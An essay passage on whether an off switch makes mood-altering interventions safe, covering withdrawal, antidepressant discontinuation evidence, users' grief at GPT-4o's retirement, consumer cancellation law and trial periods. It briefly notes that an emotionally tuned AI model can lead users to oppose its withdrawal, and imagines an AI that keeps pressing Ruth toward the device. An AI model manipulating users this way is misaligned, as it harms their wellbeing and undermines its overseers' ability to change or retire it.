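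Beeker and colleagues do keep one requirement for competence, that patients have a basic interest in their own wellbeing. They draw it from a case reported by other doctors, in which a 49-year-old woman with depression heard that electroconvulsive therapy carried a risk of death of about one in 3,000 and consented because she hoped to be the one who died. She understood the information and expressed a clear choice, but Beeker and colleagues still consider her incompetent, because consent exists to protect patients and she was using it to get hurt. Doctors can check for this basic interest without deciding which of a patient's values are truly hers. The fifth condition similarly depends on whether Ruth would still act if she were coming to harm, not on whether her contentment is authentic.

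On this approach, feeling alienated can even be a good sign. Richter cites Parkinson's patients who said after stimulation that they felt like a robot or "an electric doll". The philosopher Françoise Baylis took such remarks as signs of a threat to agency, but Richter replies that only someone with an autonomous self could notice the dissociation. These patients are unhappy, but they can still object to what has happened to them. Ruth feels entirely like herself, which is more pleasant but gives her doctors less evidence that she is still autonomous.

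The Mental Health Act had looser emergency safeguards for reversible treatments. Pugh and colleagues explain that doctors could give a hazardous treatment without consent to prevent a serious deterioration if it was reversible, but one that was both hazardous and irreversible had to be immediately necessary to save the patient's life. If Parliament had simply added brain stimulation to the rules for destructive surgery, doctors might lawfully have switched on an implanted device without consent to stop a patient behaving violently, which Pugh and colleagues wanted to rule out. They also argued that stimulation needs a stricter test of capacity than destructive surgery because it is ongoing, so patients' values may change during treatment and doctors may have to seek consent again.

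Patients usually make those later decisions with the current on. Pugh and colleagues contrast this with taking tablets, where the patient decides each day to continue, even if only by habit, and often when the last dose has partly worn off. A patient with a stimulator has to decide to stop, and usually has no regular reminder of what life without the current is like. Ruth has used her device for a year without a break, so she has not compared the two states since she first switched it on.

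## Withdrawal: when going back is itself harmful

So far Ruth has been able to go back without harm, and the earlier calculation of the switch's value assumed this. Many real interventions are harder to leave. A person who stops may feel worse for weeks than if she had never started, and may resume just to end the misery. She then fails the fourth condition set out earlier, that she can bear the effects of stopping. The misery can also convince her that the intervention helps her far more than it does.

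### The opponent process

In 1974 the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that any strong feeling sets off an opposite reaction, which brings the person back towards neutral. They called the original feeling the a-process and the reaction the b-process, or opponent process. The opponent process builds up slowly and outlasts the feeling that caused it. With repetition it grows stronger and lasts longer, while the original feeling stays as strong as it was. The person's overall feeling is the difference between the two.

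One of their examples was parachuting. Beginners are terrified in the air and dazed on the ground, but after many jumps the terror shrinks to nervousness, and landing brings an exhilaration that can last for hours. With repeated drug use, the pleasure shrinks instead, and the misery afterwards grows.

Suppose Ruth's device worked this way, and let zero be how she would feel if she had never used it.

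| Stage | Pleasant process | Opponent process | Feeling with the device | Feeling just after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks | 10 | 2 | 8 | −2 |
| After long use | 10 | 8 | 2 | −8 |
| If the opponent process kept growing | 10 | 12 | −2 | −12 |

The gap between staying and leaving is 10 in every row, because stopping removes the pleasant process and leaves the opponent process. If Ruth judged the device by what happened when she turned it off, she would rate it as highly after long use as at the start, though by then it adds only 2. In the last row she would be better off if she had never used the device, but turning it off would still make her feel much worse.

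Leaving also hurts more the longer she waits. If the opponent process halves each week after she stops, the misery adds up to 4 in total when she leaves early (2, then 1, then a half, and so on) and 16 when she leaves late. Now suppose the device also does her 5 a week of harm that she doesn't feel, such as lost friendships, and that this harm would end when she stopped. After long use, staying is then worth −3 a week (2 she feels minus 5 she doesn't). Leaving would put her ahead by the end of the sixth week, but in the first week she would feel a drop from 2 to −8 and feel no benefit.

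In Solomon and Corbit's model, the opponent process eventually fades and the person returns to zero. From the late 1990s the neuroscientists George Koob and Michel Le Moal argued that in addiction the process has no time to fade before the next dose, so what is left accumulates and lowers the baseline. If Ruth's resting level had sunk to −3, switching off the device would leave her in a new state that the device had caused, possibly for a long time. She would not return to how she was last autumn, or to how she would be now if she had never had it.

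### Whether withdrawal explains relapse

Koob's later versions of the theory keep the claim that people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but deny that this is the main problem. They argue that if it were, relieving the distress would end the addiction. They cite a study of cocaine users in which stopping high doses caused modest, fairly brief symptoms and no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days. Withdrawal also fades within days or weeks, too soon to explain the late relapses described earlier. Craving can be stronger after a month without the drug than in the first few days, which fits their theory that sensitized wanting persists.

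They also question Koob's view that a stress chemical called corticotropin-releasing factor causes much of the misery. Pleasant food can trigger its release too, and rats seek out stimulation of it in some parts of the brain, which would be odd if it simply made them miserable.

Opioids are a harder case for Robinson and Berridge's theory, because opioid withdrawal is severe and the evidence that opioids act through dopamine is mixed. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026), they respond to critics who cite scans of people addicted to heroin, in whom a 50-milligram dose produced a euphoric high but did not measurably raise dopamine. If opioids do not act through dopamine, a sensitized dopamine system cannot be driving people back to heroin, and withdrawal might explain more of their relapse.

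Robinson and Berridge reply that the people in those scans had used heroin for about a decade and had taken methadone the day before, and that tolerance hides sensitization at that stage. Two other studies found that opioids did release dopamine in people who were not dependent on them. Robinson and Berridge concede that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory.

Each theory may be right about a different stage, with withdrawal mattering most in the first weeks after stopping and sensitized wanting in the months and years that follow. Ruth's device could produce withdrawal without craving. Most people would not then call her addicted, but she would still have a bad few weeks if she pressed the switch. Antidepressants are the best-studied similar case. People rarely crave them but can feel ill when they stop taking them.

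### Stopping antidepressants

Estimates of how many people have symptoms after stopping depend heavily on how researchers measure them. *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Henssler and colleagues, 2024) pooled 79 studies with about 21,000 patients. After stopping an antidepressant, 31 per cent had at least one symptom and 2.8 per cent had severe symptoms, compared with 17 per cent and 0.6 per cent after stopping a placebo. Stopping a placebo can't cause withdrawal, so some of the 31 per cent must reflect expectation or ordinary headaches and poor sleep. Henssler and colleagues concluded that stopping the drug causes symptoms in about one patient in six or seven. When they compared drug and placebo only within randomised trials, the difference was 8 percentage points.

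Kalfas, Tsapekos and colleagues (2025), in *Incidence and nature of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms*, reviewed 50 randomised trials with 17,828 participants. A week after stopping antidepressants, people had on average about one more symptom from a standard 43-item checklist than people who had carried on or had stopped a placebo. The usual threshold for a withdrawal syndrome is four symptoms. An average of one could mean that most people have no extra symptoms and a few have many.

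Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*, re-examined the 62 groups of patients behind Henssler's 31 per cent. For 52 of them, the figures came from sources such as side effects that patients happened to mention, or the source was unclear. Only five studies, with 601 people, had asked systematically about withdrawal symptoms, and in those studies 55 per cent of people had them. The confidence interval is wide, from 31 to 81 per cent, and the figure includes symptoms that people would have had after stopping a placebo.

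Henssler's team answered in *Double counting, double standards* (Baethge, Bschor and Henssler, 2025). In one study, 44 per cent of people reported symptoms on the standard checklist after stopping a placebo, so a checklist can also overstate withdrawal. The team admitted one error, but found the overall figure was still 31 per cent after accepting Moncrieff's judgement on every doubtful point.

These studies are weak evidence about people who have taken the drugs for years. The patients in Henssler's review had taken them for less than six months on average. According to Moncrieff and colleagues, half of British users have taken them for over a year, and almost half of American users for over five years. Kalfas's review has the same weakness. *False reassurances based on inadequate data not helpful*, a reply from Moncrieff's side, points out that ten of the 11 studies in the review's main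 analysis involved people who had taken the drugs for three months or less.

Opponent-process theory predicts that withdrawal gets worse with longer use. Baethge and colleagues report that none of the three recent meta-analyses found a statistically significant effect of treatment length, but they call the evidence inconclusive. The reviews included so few long-term users that they could easily have missed an effect. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* says that up to half of patients may have symptoms after long-term antidepressant use. These are generally mild to moderate and clear up within a few weeks. Some last much longer, but nobody knows how often. Rennwald and Hengartner (2025), in *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome (PAWS) after stopping antidepressants*, searched for research on symptoms lasting at least six weeks and found only seven suitable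 studies.

### Telling withdrawal from relapse

Someone who feels dreadful after stopping an antidepressant may be in withdrawal, or her depression may be coming back. The ANTLER trial, which Lewis, Marston and colleagues report in *Trial of Discontinuation vs Maintenance of Antidepressants in Primary Care*, shows how hard it is to tell which. They recruited 478 patients from 150 general practices in England. All had taken an antidepressant for at least nine months, most for more than three years, and felt well enough to consider stopping. The researchers randomly assigned half to continue and half to switch to a placebo after two months of reduced doses, or one month for those on fluoxetine, which leaves the body slowly. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was in which group.

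Within a year, 56 per cent of those who stopped their antidepressant had relapsed, compared with 39 per cent of those who continued. At 12 weeks, 44 per cent of those who stopped felt worse than at their last assessment, against 21 per cent of those who continued. Those who stopped also had more withdrawal symptoms (3.1 on average, against 1.3). Nearly half of them gave up the trial capsules early, and many of these went back to an antidepressant prescribed by their own doctor.

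The trial counted patients as relapsed if they had felt low or lost interest for two weeks and also had a problem such as fatigue, poor sleep or poor concentration. Withdrawal can cause all of these. In the group that stopped, the median time to relapse was about 13 weeks. Most of the group had begun taking only placebo roughly a month earlier, so some were probably still in withdrawal. Many other trials have this problem more severely. *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication*, a review of several classes of drug, reports that continuing antidepressants cuts the risk of relapse from 40 to 20 per cent, but that the trials behind this figure often stopped the drug rapidly or abruptly.

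Kalfas and colleagues think depression that appears later, after people stop antidepressants, is relapse, because stopping did not raise depressive symptom scores in five studies of people with depression. Moncrieff and colleagues think researchers often mistake withdrawal for relapse. Volkmann, Abulikemu and colleagues (2025), in *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?*, looked for this mistake in 103 recovered patients who had decided to stop. Half of those who stopped had four or more withdrawal symptoms, compared with 21 per cent of those assigned to wait.

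Withdrawal and depressive symptoms rose closely together, with withdrawal peaking about 22 days after stopping and depressive symptoms about six days later. If doctors were mistaking lingering withdrawal for relapse, a larger share of the relapsed patients than of the others should have ended the study with the same symptoms they had in withdrawal. The share was 43 per cent among relapsed patients and 39 per cent among the others, too small a difference to suggest a systematic mistake. But only about 30 patients relapsed, so the study could have missed a mistake that affected a few of them.

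This uncertainty would matter to Ruth if her device caused withdrawal. If she pressed the switch and felt terrible for three weeks, her old grief might have returned, or she might be feeling only the opponent process. Switching the device back on would make her feel better in either case, so she could not tell the cause from her relief. She could easily conclude that she had been this miserable before the device, and never try again. In ANTLER, 44 per cent of those who stopped got through the year without relapsing, so many people who feel bad after stopping would probably be well without the drug. But others would not be, and depression can be fatal, so nobody should simply tell patients to wait it out.

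### When someone else ends it

Ruth would at least choose when to have her bad three weeks, but a stimulator can stop because its battery runs out or because surgeons have to remove an infected device. The earlier cases of obsessive-compulsive disorder and dystonia show that symptoms can return within hours or days, though the return of an illness is not necessarily withdrawal. The danger can be greater in Parkinson's disease. Neurologists have described a rare withdrawal syndrome in people who have had the disease for many years, in which a sudden stop causes severe rigidity and fever. Medication may not make up for the lost stimulation, and some patients have died. An off switch gives such a patient very little protection, even if she controls it and badly wants to use it.

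Companies have also altered or withdrawn AI systems that users were attached to. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes two early cases. In 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and some users felt that their companion had died. When another app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service, while others grieved for it as they would for a person.

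Lai's own study concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT for most users in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Lai analysed 1,482 posts and found that about 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model and 13 per cent described relying on it, for example at work.

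OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from the whole dispute over the model. Among those that gave a reason for keeping it, 37 per cent mentioned trust or the relationship and 28 per cent said nothing else was equivalent. Only 2 per cent of all usable posts were mainly about finding an alternative.

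These posts cannot show how common such distress was. Lai's came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and people may exaggerate in public. For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 people in China who had emotional relationships with AI systems, and 63 per cent described distress at the AI being unavailable or losing its memory of them. But the interviewees were recruited because they were attached to an AI, and some of the questions were hypothetical. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,506 popular posts in a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, and identifies coping with model updates and loss as one of six main themes. Members also reported benefits, such as feeling less lonely.

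Distress at losing something does not show that it was harmful. A widow's grief is not evidence that her marriage was bad for her, and some of these users may have lost something that was good for them. Distress does not establish an opponent process either, although the Kirk trial, where attachment rose as enjoyment fell, is at least consistent with one. The protests do show that people can suffer from a withdrawal they did not choose, and that their distress can stop the people in charge from making a change. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. OpenAI could switch GPT-4o off, but when it did so in August 2025, it reversed the decision within days. The same sort of protest would also protect a model that was harming its users.

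### Tapering

The usual remedy for withdrawal is to taper, reducing the dose in steps so that the body can adjust. The opponent-process arithmetic shows why this might work. Suppose that after long use the opponent process settles at four-fifths of the pleasant process, and that Ruth turns the device down in five equal steps, waiting each time for it to settle. Her mood would dip to 0 after the first cut and to −1.6 after the last, whereas switching the device off at once would drop it to −8. Because the dips deepen towards the end, smaller cuts at low settings would be better. Some doctors also recommend smaller cuts at low doses of antidepressants, for the separate reason that small doses have a disproportionately large effect on the brain.

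The reasoning behind tapering is stronger than the evidence that it works. Volkmann and colleagues found that patients who tapered more slowly had no fewer symptoms and no lower risk of relapse. But their doctors chose the pace, and may have gone more slowly with patients they were worried about. In ANTLER, people who stopped their drug with a taper of up to two months had more withdrawal symptoms than those who stayed on it, but two months may be too short for someone who has taken a drug for years.

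Extra support doesn't obviously help either. In *Internet and Telephone Support for Discontinuing Long-Term Antidepressants*, a randomised trial, 45.5 per cent of patients with online and telephone help had stopped after six months, against 41.9 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another randomised trial, *Withdrawal of unnecessary antidepressant medication*, only 10 patients, or 7 per cent, managed to stop. They had taken the drugs for 5.7 years on average, and the rest for 9.6. Stopping may therefore get harder with longer use, though this difference could also be due to chance.

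Tapering also depends on a lasting wish to stop. Stopping all at once takes one decision, but over a six-month taper Ruth would have to turn the device down each month while the remaining current made doing so seem less important. A sister or a clinic could hold her to the schedule, but only if she agreed to let them. If Koob and Le Moal are right, a gentler taper might spare her the worst of the dip without restoring her old baseline.

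*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) proposes something similar for AI models, with gradual rollouts, clear retirement dates and a short period when both the old and new models are available. It also suggests estimating, for different groups of users, the point at which attachment makes a change practically impossible. Nobody seems to have tested these ideas properly. Wu found that posting peaked around the final retirement in February 2026, despite two weeks' notice and six months in which users could have tried the successor. But two weeks is too short to count as a taper. Wu also describes how, in the autumn of 2025, OpenAI began moving some emotional conversations to a different model partway through, regardless of which model the user had chosen, and this became a further grievance.

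### Who pays for going back

An off switch is worth less when going back is harmful. In the earlier example, adopting with a reliable return was worth 6 and waiting was worth 5. If going back does harm c, adopting is worth 6 − c/2, because the person goes back only in the half of cases that turn out badly. Waiting is better once c is above 2, even for someone who is certain to press the switch in those cases. Greater harm will also make her less likely to press the switch, which lowers its value further.

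A rule that treats reversibility as a safeguard therefore has to require evidence of how harmful withdrawal is after people have used the intervention for as long as they are likely to. A leaflet saying that users of Ruth's device felt fine when they stopped after a month would tell her little about stopping after five years. If the harm grows steadily with use, an intervention might count as reversible for the first six months and not afterwards, and she should know that before she starts. She should also know what stopping usually feels like week by week, so that she doesn't take a bad fortnight as proof that she needs the device.

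The rule also has to distinguish the harm of stopping from the benefit of continuing. Once people have used something for years, the pain of stopping is a good reason not to cut them off, but it doesn't show that the product is valuable, as a provider could claim. In the last row of the table, every user is worse off than if the product had never existed, yet every user would suffer if it vanished. Regulators could let existing users continue, or taper at their own pace, and still refuse the product to new ones.

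At present most of the burden of withdrawal falls on the person who leaves and on those around her, such as the sister who looks after her or the employer who covers for her. A provider that collects a monthly fee may even gain, because customers who dread stopping go on paying. Making the provider pay for tapering, medical care and a period of continued access would give it a reason to design products that are easy to leave. Prices would rise for everyone, including people who never want to stop, and some useful treatments might not reach the market. That is a reason to require less of providers whose products do more good, so that a treatment for severe depression carries a lighter obligation than a device for someone who feels flat. Providers would also have to set the money aside in advance, because when a service shuts down, as Soulmate did, its users may have nobody left to pay them.

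## Cooling-off rights, easy cancellation and trial periods

Consumer law usually deals with people who regret an agreement, or who keep paying out of habit, through cooling-off periods, easy cancellation rules and trial periods. These are a natural starting point for designing safeguards for Ruth, but each was made for a particular kind of mistake.

A cooling-off period suits a buyer with stable preferences who bought in a passing mood. A salesman talks her into a new roof, and a few days later she is thinking as she did before he came. Easy cancellation suits someone who already wants to leave but finds it too much effort, perhaps because she has to ring a call centre in office hours. A trial suits someone who doesn't know what a thing is like and will still judge it by her old standards after trying it. Ruth's device may change the preferences that cooling-off periods and trials rely on.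 She doesn't need easier cancellation, since her switch takes one press.

### The rules in late 2026

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued its Cooling-Off Rule in October 1972. The rule gives buyers three business days to cancel, and sellers must tell them so. According to FTC guidance, it covers certain sales made at a person's home, workplace or dormitory, or at a seller's temporary location, such as a hotel room or fairground. The FTC gives high-pressure selling as the reason. The rule doesn't cover purchases made entirely online, so it would not help Ruth.

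American law on subscriptions is patchier. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a "click to cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, shortly before businesses had to comply in full, because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of the rule's effects. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) restarted the process in March 2026 with a request for comments. For now the FTC is left with its 1973 rule, which covers only schemes such as book-of-the-month clubs. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that 25 sellers were subject to it.

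A separate 2010 law requires online sellers to get express consent before charging and to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. The FTC has also used its existing powers against Amazon and Uber, among others. The law firm ZwillGen expects a new federal rule to take years (*FTC Reopens Negative Option Rulemaking*, 2026). New York City already has its own click-to-cancel rule, which took effect on 1 October 2026 (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026).

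In the European Union, people who buy at a distance have 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason or paying a penalty. Since 19 June 2026, online sellers have also had to provide a prominent withdrawal function on the website or app where the customer made the contract. ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* describes the aim as making withdrawal as effortless as signing up. Lawmakers also hoped the function would make more people aware of the right.

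The UK has a similar 14-day right for online purchases and is adding rules for subscriptions under a 2024 Act. Sellers will have to send reminders, let anyone who joined online leave online, and allow a second 14-day cooling-off period after a trial, or a contract of a year or more, renews automatically. In April 2026 the government expected the rules to start in spring 2027, but it has since brought the date forward to January 2027 in *PM starts roll out of ‘everyday fixes’ on the cost of living*. The details are in *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* (2026), a draft that both Houses of Parliament have to approve.

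The UK government's *Government response to consultation on the implementation of the new subscription contracts* describes two rules that matter for a product like Ruth's. Someone who wants digital content straight away must agree to lose the initial cooling-off right once supply begins. Businesses insisted on this because they feared customers would "binge and cancel", watching a great deal in a few days and then claiming most of their money back. If a seller fails to tell customers about the cooling-off right, that right can last up to 12 months.

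### How often people cancel

Buyers seem to use cooling-off rights very little. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses that had to offer them, and they reported that customers rarely cancelled. In his subtitle, he describes the American experience as forty years of "illusory consumer protection". Low use doesn't quite show that the protection is illusory, since most buyers may have been content, and salespeople may push less hard when they know a customer can cancel. But some buyers will have forgotten the right, never read about it, or felt awkward about using it.

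The evidence is clearer that people keep paying for subscriptions they don't want. The UK government counts about 155 million active subscriptions and estimates that 9.7 million of them, around 6 per cent, are unwanted, costing people £1.6 billion a year. An estimated 3.6 million of the unwanted subscriptions, more than a third, began as free or discounted trials, which are supposed to help people decide, and rolled over into paid contracts. Citizens Advice, a British charity, found that over 13 million people had taken out a subscription by accident in a single year.

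In *Selling Subscriptions*, the economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney measured this inertia using records from a large payment card network. When a bank replaces a customer's card, a subscription that would normally continue until cancelled may end unless the customer enters the new card details. In the ten popular services they studied, far more subscriptions ended in months when cards were replaced than in other months. They estimated that customers' inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14 per cent and more than 200 per cent, depending on the service.

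Some of those lapses could also have been mistakes by people who liked the service but never got round to typing in a number. But many subscribers had evidently been paying for something they didn't value enough to spend two minutes keeping. The service hadn't altered their judgement; they had just never had to decide whether to keep paying.

### Continuing by default or ending by default

American regulators use the term "negative option" for an arrangement that treats a customer's silence as acceptance. Ruth's device is an extreme example, because it keeps running until she presses the switch, and she pays no bill that might make her think about it. The alternative is a device that stops after, say, three months unless she renews it.

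We can see what this would change in the earlier example, where adopting was worth 1 + 5(q − r), with q the chance that a user reverses a bad change and r the chance that she reverses a good one. Suppose that 40% of the users the device helps, and 40% of those it harms, never consider whether to keep it. Of the rest, everyone it helps chooses to keep it, and half of those it harms stop using it.

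| Arrangement | q | r | Value of adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues unless the user stops it | 0.3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Ends unless the user renews it | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Ends unless renewed, and some users come back | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

Changing the default has no net effect in the second row, because it rescues some inattentive users whom the device was harming but cuts off an equal number whom it was helping. The third row is more realistic. Users who lose a helpful device will often notice and ask for it back, and here half of them do. Probably fewer of those the device was harming will ask for it back (a quarter, in the table), since the current has faded and they can feel what they lost while it was on. Users therefore tend to correct a mistaken lapse, while a harmful device that continues by default may run for years.

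This argument fails where a lapse in treatment is dangerous. Some Parkinson's patients have died after their stimulation stopped suddenly, and nobody should have to remember a renewal date to avoid that. A lapse may also be dangerous in severe depression. Ruth would have a flat week, so an end date would do her little harm.

British ministers considered something close to this for digital subscriptions. Under one option, sellers would have needed the customer's active consent to continue supply after a trial or a long contract ended. Most businesses called this unworkable, partly because supply might have to pause until the customer answered. The government instead let contracts renew automatically and gave people 14 days afterwards to cancel for a partial refund. That is reasonable for a film service, because a customer annoyed by the charge will still be annoyed when she sees it on her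 bank statement in the second week. But if Ruth doesn't mind the renewal, she will have no reason to cancel during those 14 days.

An ending date also doesn't help the three in ten who would choose to keep a device that is harming them. It can revive a dormant wish to stop, but someone who craves the device, or has come to think her old friends were holding her back, will renew at once. A provider could make this worse by turning the current up slightly in the fortnight before the renewal date. Subscription companies can only offer discounts, which the British rules allow as long as the offers don't frustrate or unreasonably prolong the customer's exit. For a mood device, the rule would need to keep the settings fixed while the user decides.

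### When the right to cancel should run out

Consumer advocates usually want longer cooling-off periods. Extra time lets a roof buyer get a second quote, and her opinion of the roof is at least as sound on day fourteen as on day one. Ruth's judgement may get worse with time, since each week with the current on could make her a little less likely to mind its effects. Her right to cancel the device has to run out before the change takes hold, because otherwise the changed Ruth would be the one deciding whether to use it. British law extends the cancellation period by up to 12 months when a seller fails to tell the buyer about the right to cancel, but by the end of such an extension Ruth might no longer want to cancel.

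The safest arrangement is to run the whole cooling-off period before anyone switches the device on. Ruth would agree, wait two weeks, and confirm. Under European rules for goods, the 14 days start when the parcel arrives, and she could be wearing the device that evening. The British waiver for digital content is worse. People who feel low want relief now, so Ruth would very likely tick the box giving up her right, and she would lose it when the current started. A regulator could forbid the waiver for anything that acts on mood. Ruth would lose two weeks of cheerfulness by waiting, but the delay could be cruel to someone with severe depression, and doctors would need a way round it.

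A two-week wait before starting protects Ruth from a decision made on a bad evening. She might have agreed on the anniversary of her father's death and feel differently ten days later. She learns nothing from the wait about what the device will do. The wait also works only if she is left alone. That was easy to arrange when the pressure came from a salesman who left after his visit, but the AI system that offered her the device talks to her every day. If it kept mentioning how much better she could feel, she would have no chance to cool off, so it would have to drop the subject until she raised it.

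### Why a trial is attractive

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) provides the best argument for letting Ruth try the device instead of only thinking about it. Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can be transformative. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, such as what durian fruit tastes like. It is personally transformative if it changes what she cares about most, or her sense of who she is. Some experiences, such as having a child, may be both.

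Paul's best-known example is a chance to become a vampire, with no way back. Your friends have all done it and love it, but they tell you that you can't understand what it's like until you are one. The usual advice is to work out how much you would value each outcome and how likely it is. Paul argues that you can't follow this advice, because you don't know what being a vampire is like, and by the time you find out, you will have a vampire's preferences.

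People can't learn from reading whether they would like durian, but they can find out from a mouthful, which won't change their tastes. A trial is the ideal way to decide when people can learn from an experience without being changed by it. A trial would help with part of Ruth's problem in this way. She can't learn from a leaflet what it is like to remember her father with the current on. It might feel like forgetting him, and if so, she could find that out in an afternoon and take the device off for good.

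Some philosophers reply to Paul that people don't need to know what an experience is like, since they can look at how similar people fared. A good study of several hundred users would tell Ruth a lot. Paul worries that someone who relied only on such evidence would be choosing her own life as an outsider would, setting aside what it would be like for her. That worry seems too strict for questions like whether users keep their friends, where an outsider's view is what Ruth needs. It is more persuasive about how the device feels, which Ruth could learn from a trial.

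Paul proposes that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. Ruth might sincerely want to, but that could only be a reason to start the trial, not to stop it, because she would find out who she became whatever the trial did to her.

### How long a trial would have to be

The vampire example also shows how a trial period can fail. Suppose you became a vampire, and the change wore off after a month unless you chose to make it permanent. By then you would have a vampire's tastes, so you would presumably choose to stay one. You would have learned what being a vampire is like, but you would no longer be the person who wanted to find out. A trial of Ruth's device has a milder form of the same problem, because a trial long enough to inform her may be long enough to change how she judges what she learns.

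How serious this is depends on which happens faster. Suppose the device is harming Ruth, and that there is an even chance of the harm showing itself within four weeks, an even chance of it showing within the next four if it hasn't already, and so on. Suppose too that the chance of her caring enough to act halves every g weeks. If she makes her decision after t weeks, the chance that she stops is

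q = (1 − 2^(−t/4)) × 2^(−t/g)

The left-hand factor rises over time as the harm comes to light, and the right-hand factor falls as she stops minding. The best trial length maximizes their product.

| Her motive halves every | Best length of trial | Chance the harm has shown | Chance she still minds enough | Chance she stops (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.3 weeks | 20% | 41% | 0.08 |
| 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
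| 16 weeks | 9 weeks | 80% | 67% | 0.53 |
| 72 weeks | 17 weeks | 95% | 85% | 0.80 |

These figures are invented, and real harms and motives won't follow such smooth curves, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the details. When learning and changing go at the same speed, even the best trial catches only a quarter of the harmful cases. To reach 0.8, the point at which adopting matched waiting in the earlier example, the motive has to last about eighteen times as long as learning takes. A trial that runs past the best length catches fewer harmful cases. If Ruth's motive halves every 16 weeks and she tries the device for a year, q falls to about 0.1.

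Slow harms, such as the lapse of her friendships over most of a year, are the hardest for a trial to catch. If half of such harms show within thirty weeks, her motive to cancel would have to take at least ten years to halve for a trial to have a 0.8 chance of catching one in time.

That standard applies when she could learn as much by waiting. If trying the device is the only way to find out, and she loses 1 by trying it, the earlier example needs a q of only 0.2, and the second row of the table passes. So a trial that is unlikely to catch harm can still be worth having if she couldn't have learned the same things from other people's experience. But a user who finishes the trial and carries on isn't necessarily doing well.

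### Short, weak and staged trials

A week-long trial probably wouldn't change Ruth's values much, and it would be long enough to reveal harms that show quickly, such as migraines, and to let her learn what her grief feels like under the current. But first impressions can mislead. In the Kirk trial, most of the warm chatbots' early advantage in engagement had gone within a month. If Ruth's device set off an opponent process, she would feel most of the pleasure in the first weeks and very little of the withdrawal. A short trial would then make the device seem better than it is, even though her judgement was intact.

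A low dose might also alter Ruth's standards less, but this helps only if lowering the current slows the change in her more than it slows her learning. If it slows both equally, the trial takes longer and the table looks the same. A low setting may also be a poor guide to a high one. The German patient whose anxiety vanished at 4 volts was very anxious again at 5, which nobody could have predicted from the lower settings. Low doses are most useful for finding out whether someone reacts unusually badly, and doctors often start treatments with them.

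A staged trial combines the two. Ruth starts with a low setting for a week, then tries a higher one for longer, and decides at each step whether to continue. She never commits herself to much at once, but she makes each decision after the previous stage has had its effect. If she compares each stage only with the one before, she might approve ten small steps whose combined result she would have refused at the outset. As Varelius pointed out, slow changes can be harder to notice than sudden ones.

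The stages work better if Ruth decides beforehand what would make her stop. Before the device goes on, she could write that she will not move up a stage if she has seen neither friend for six weeks or has missed three classes in a row. These tests use her old standards, and she can check them easily without insight into her own mood. She will not think of everything, and she may be wrong about what matters. The list might also stop the trial for a bad reason, such as both friends being abroad, so it is better as a trigger for a pause and a conversation than as an automatic end.

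It would also help to introduce the intervention in stages across users as well as doses. A provider could let fifty users reach the full setting and follow them for a year before offering it to anyone else. Ruth would then learn about slow harms from their experience while she was still on a low setting or on none. The first fifty would face those harms without that warning, so they would deserve closer supervision than she gets.

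Even a good list doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. At the third stage Ruth may read her own note about the two friends, agree that she hasn't seen them since the spring, and move up anyway. Her sister could stop her, but only if Ruth had given her that power before the trial began.

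## Whether leaving the undo option unused shows endorsement

A provider who wanted to show that Ruth approves of her device would probably point out that she has had the switch for a year and never pressed it.

1. Ruth can reverse the change.
2. She knows that she can.
3. She has not done so.
4. Therefore she endorses it.

Inferring that Ruth endorses the change because she has not pressed the switch assumes that she would have pressed it by now if she did not. People often make similar inferences about one another and are usually right. A man who has eaten lunch at the same café every Friday for ten years probably likes the food, and he would have gone elsewhere if the lunches had made him ill. But Ruth's device may have affected whether she would press the switch if she did not endorse the change.

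### What the premises leave out

Even if Ruth came to see the whole thing as a mistake, she might leave the device on, because turning it off would not bring back the year or her lost friends, and would make her start to feel their loss. A defender of the argument could reply that leaving it on would then be a sensible choice. That may be so, but she would be endorsing the decision to continue, not the change that made continuing the better option.

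Ruth also knows where the switch is, but she may not know what she would be undoing. If she thinks her friends drifted off because they were busy, she has no reason to connect their absence with the device. Nobody fully understands why they want what they want, though, and it would be unfair to disregard people's choices for that reason. John Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* argues that a liberal state should not demand more self-knowledge from its citizens than they can generally achieve. That is a good reason to let Ruth's choices stand, but her inaction still doesn't show that she endorses an effect she has never noticed.

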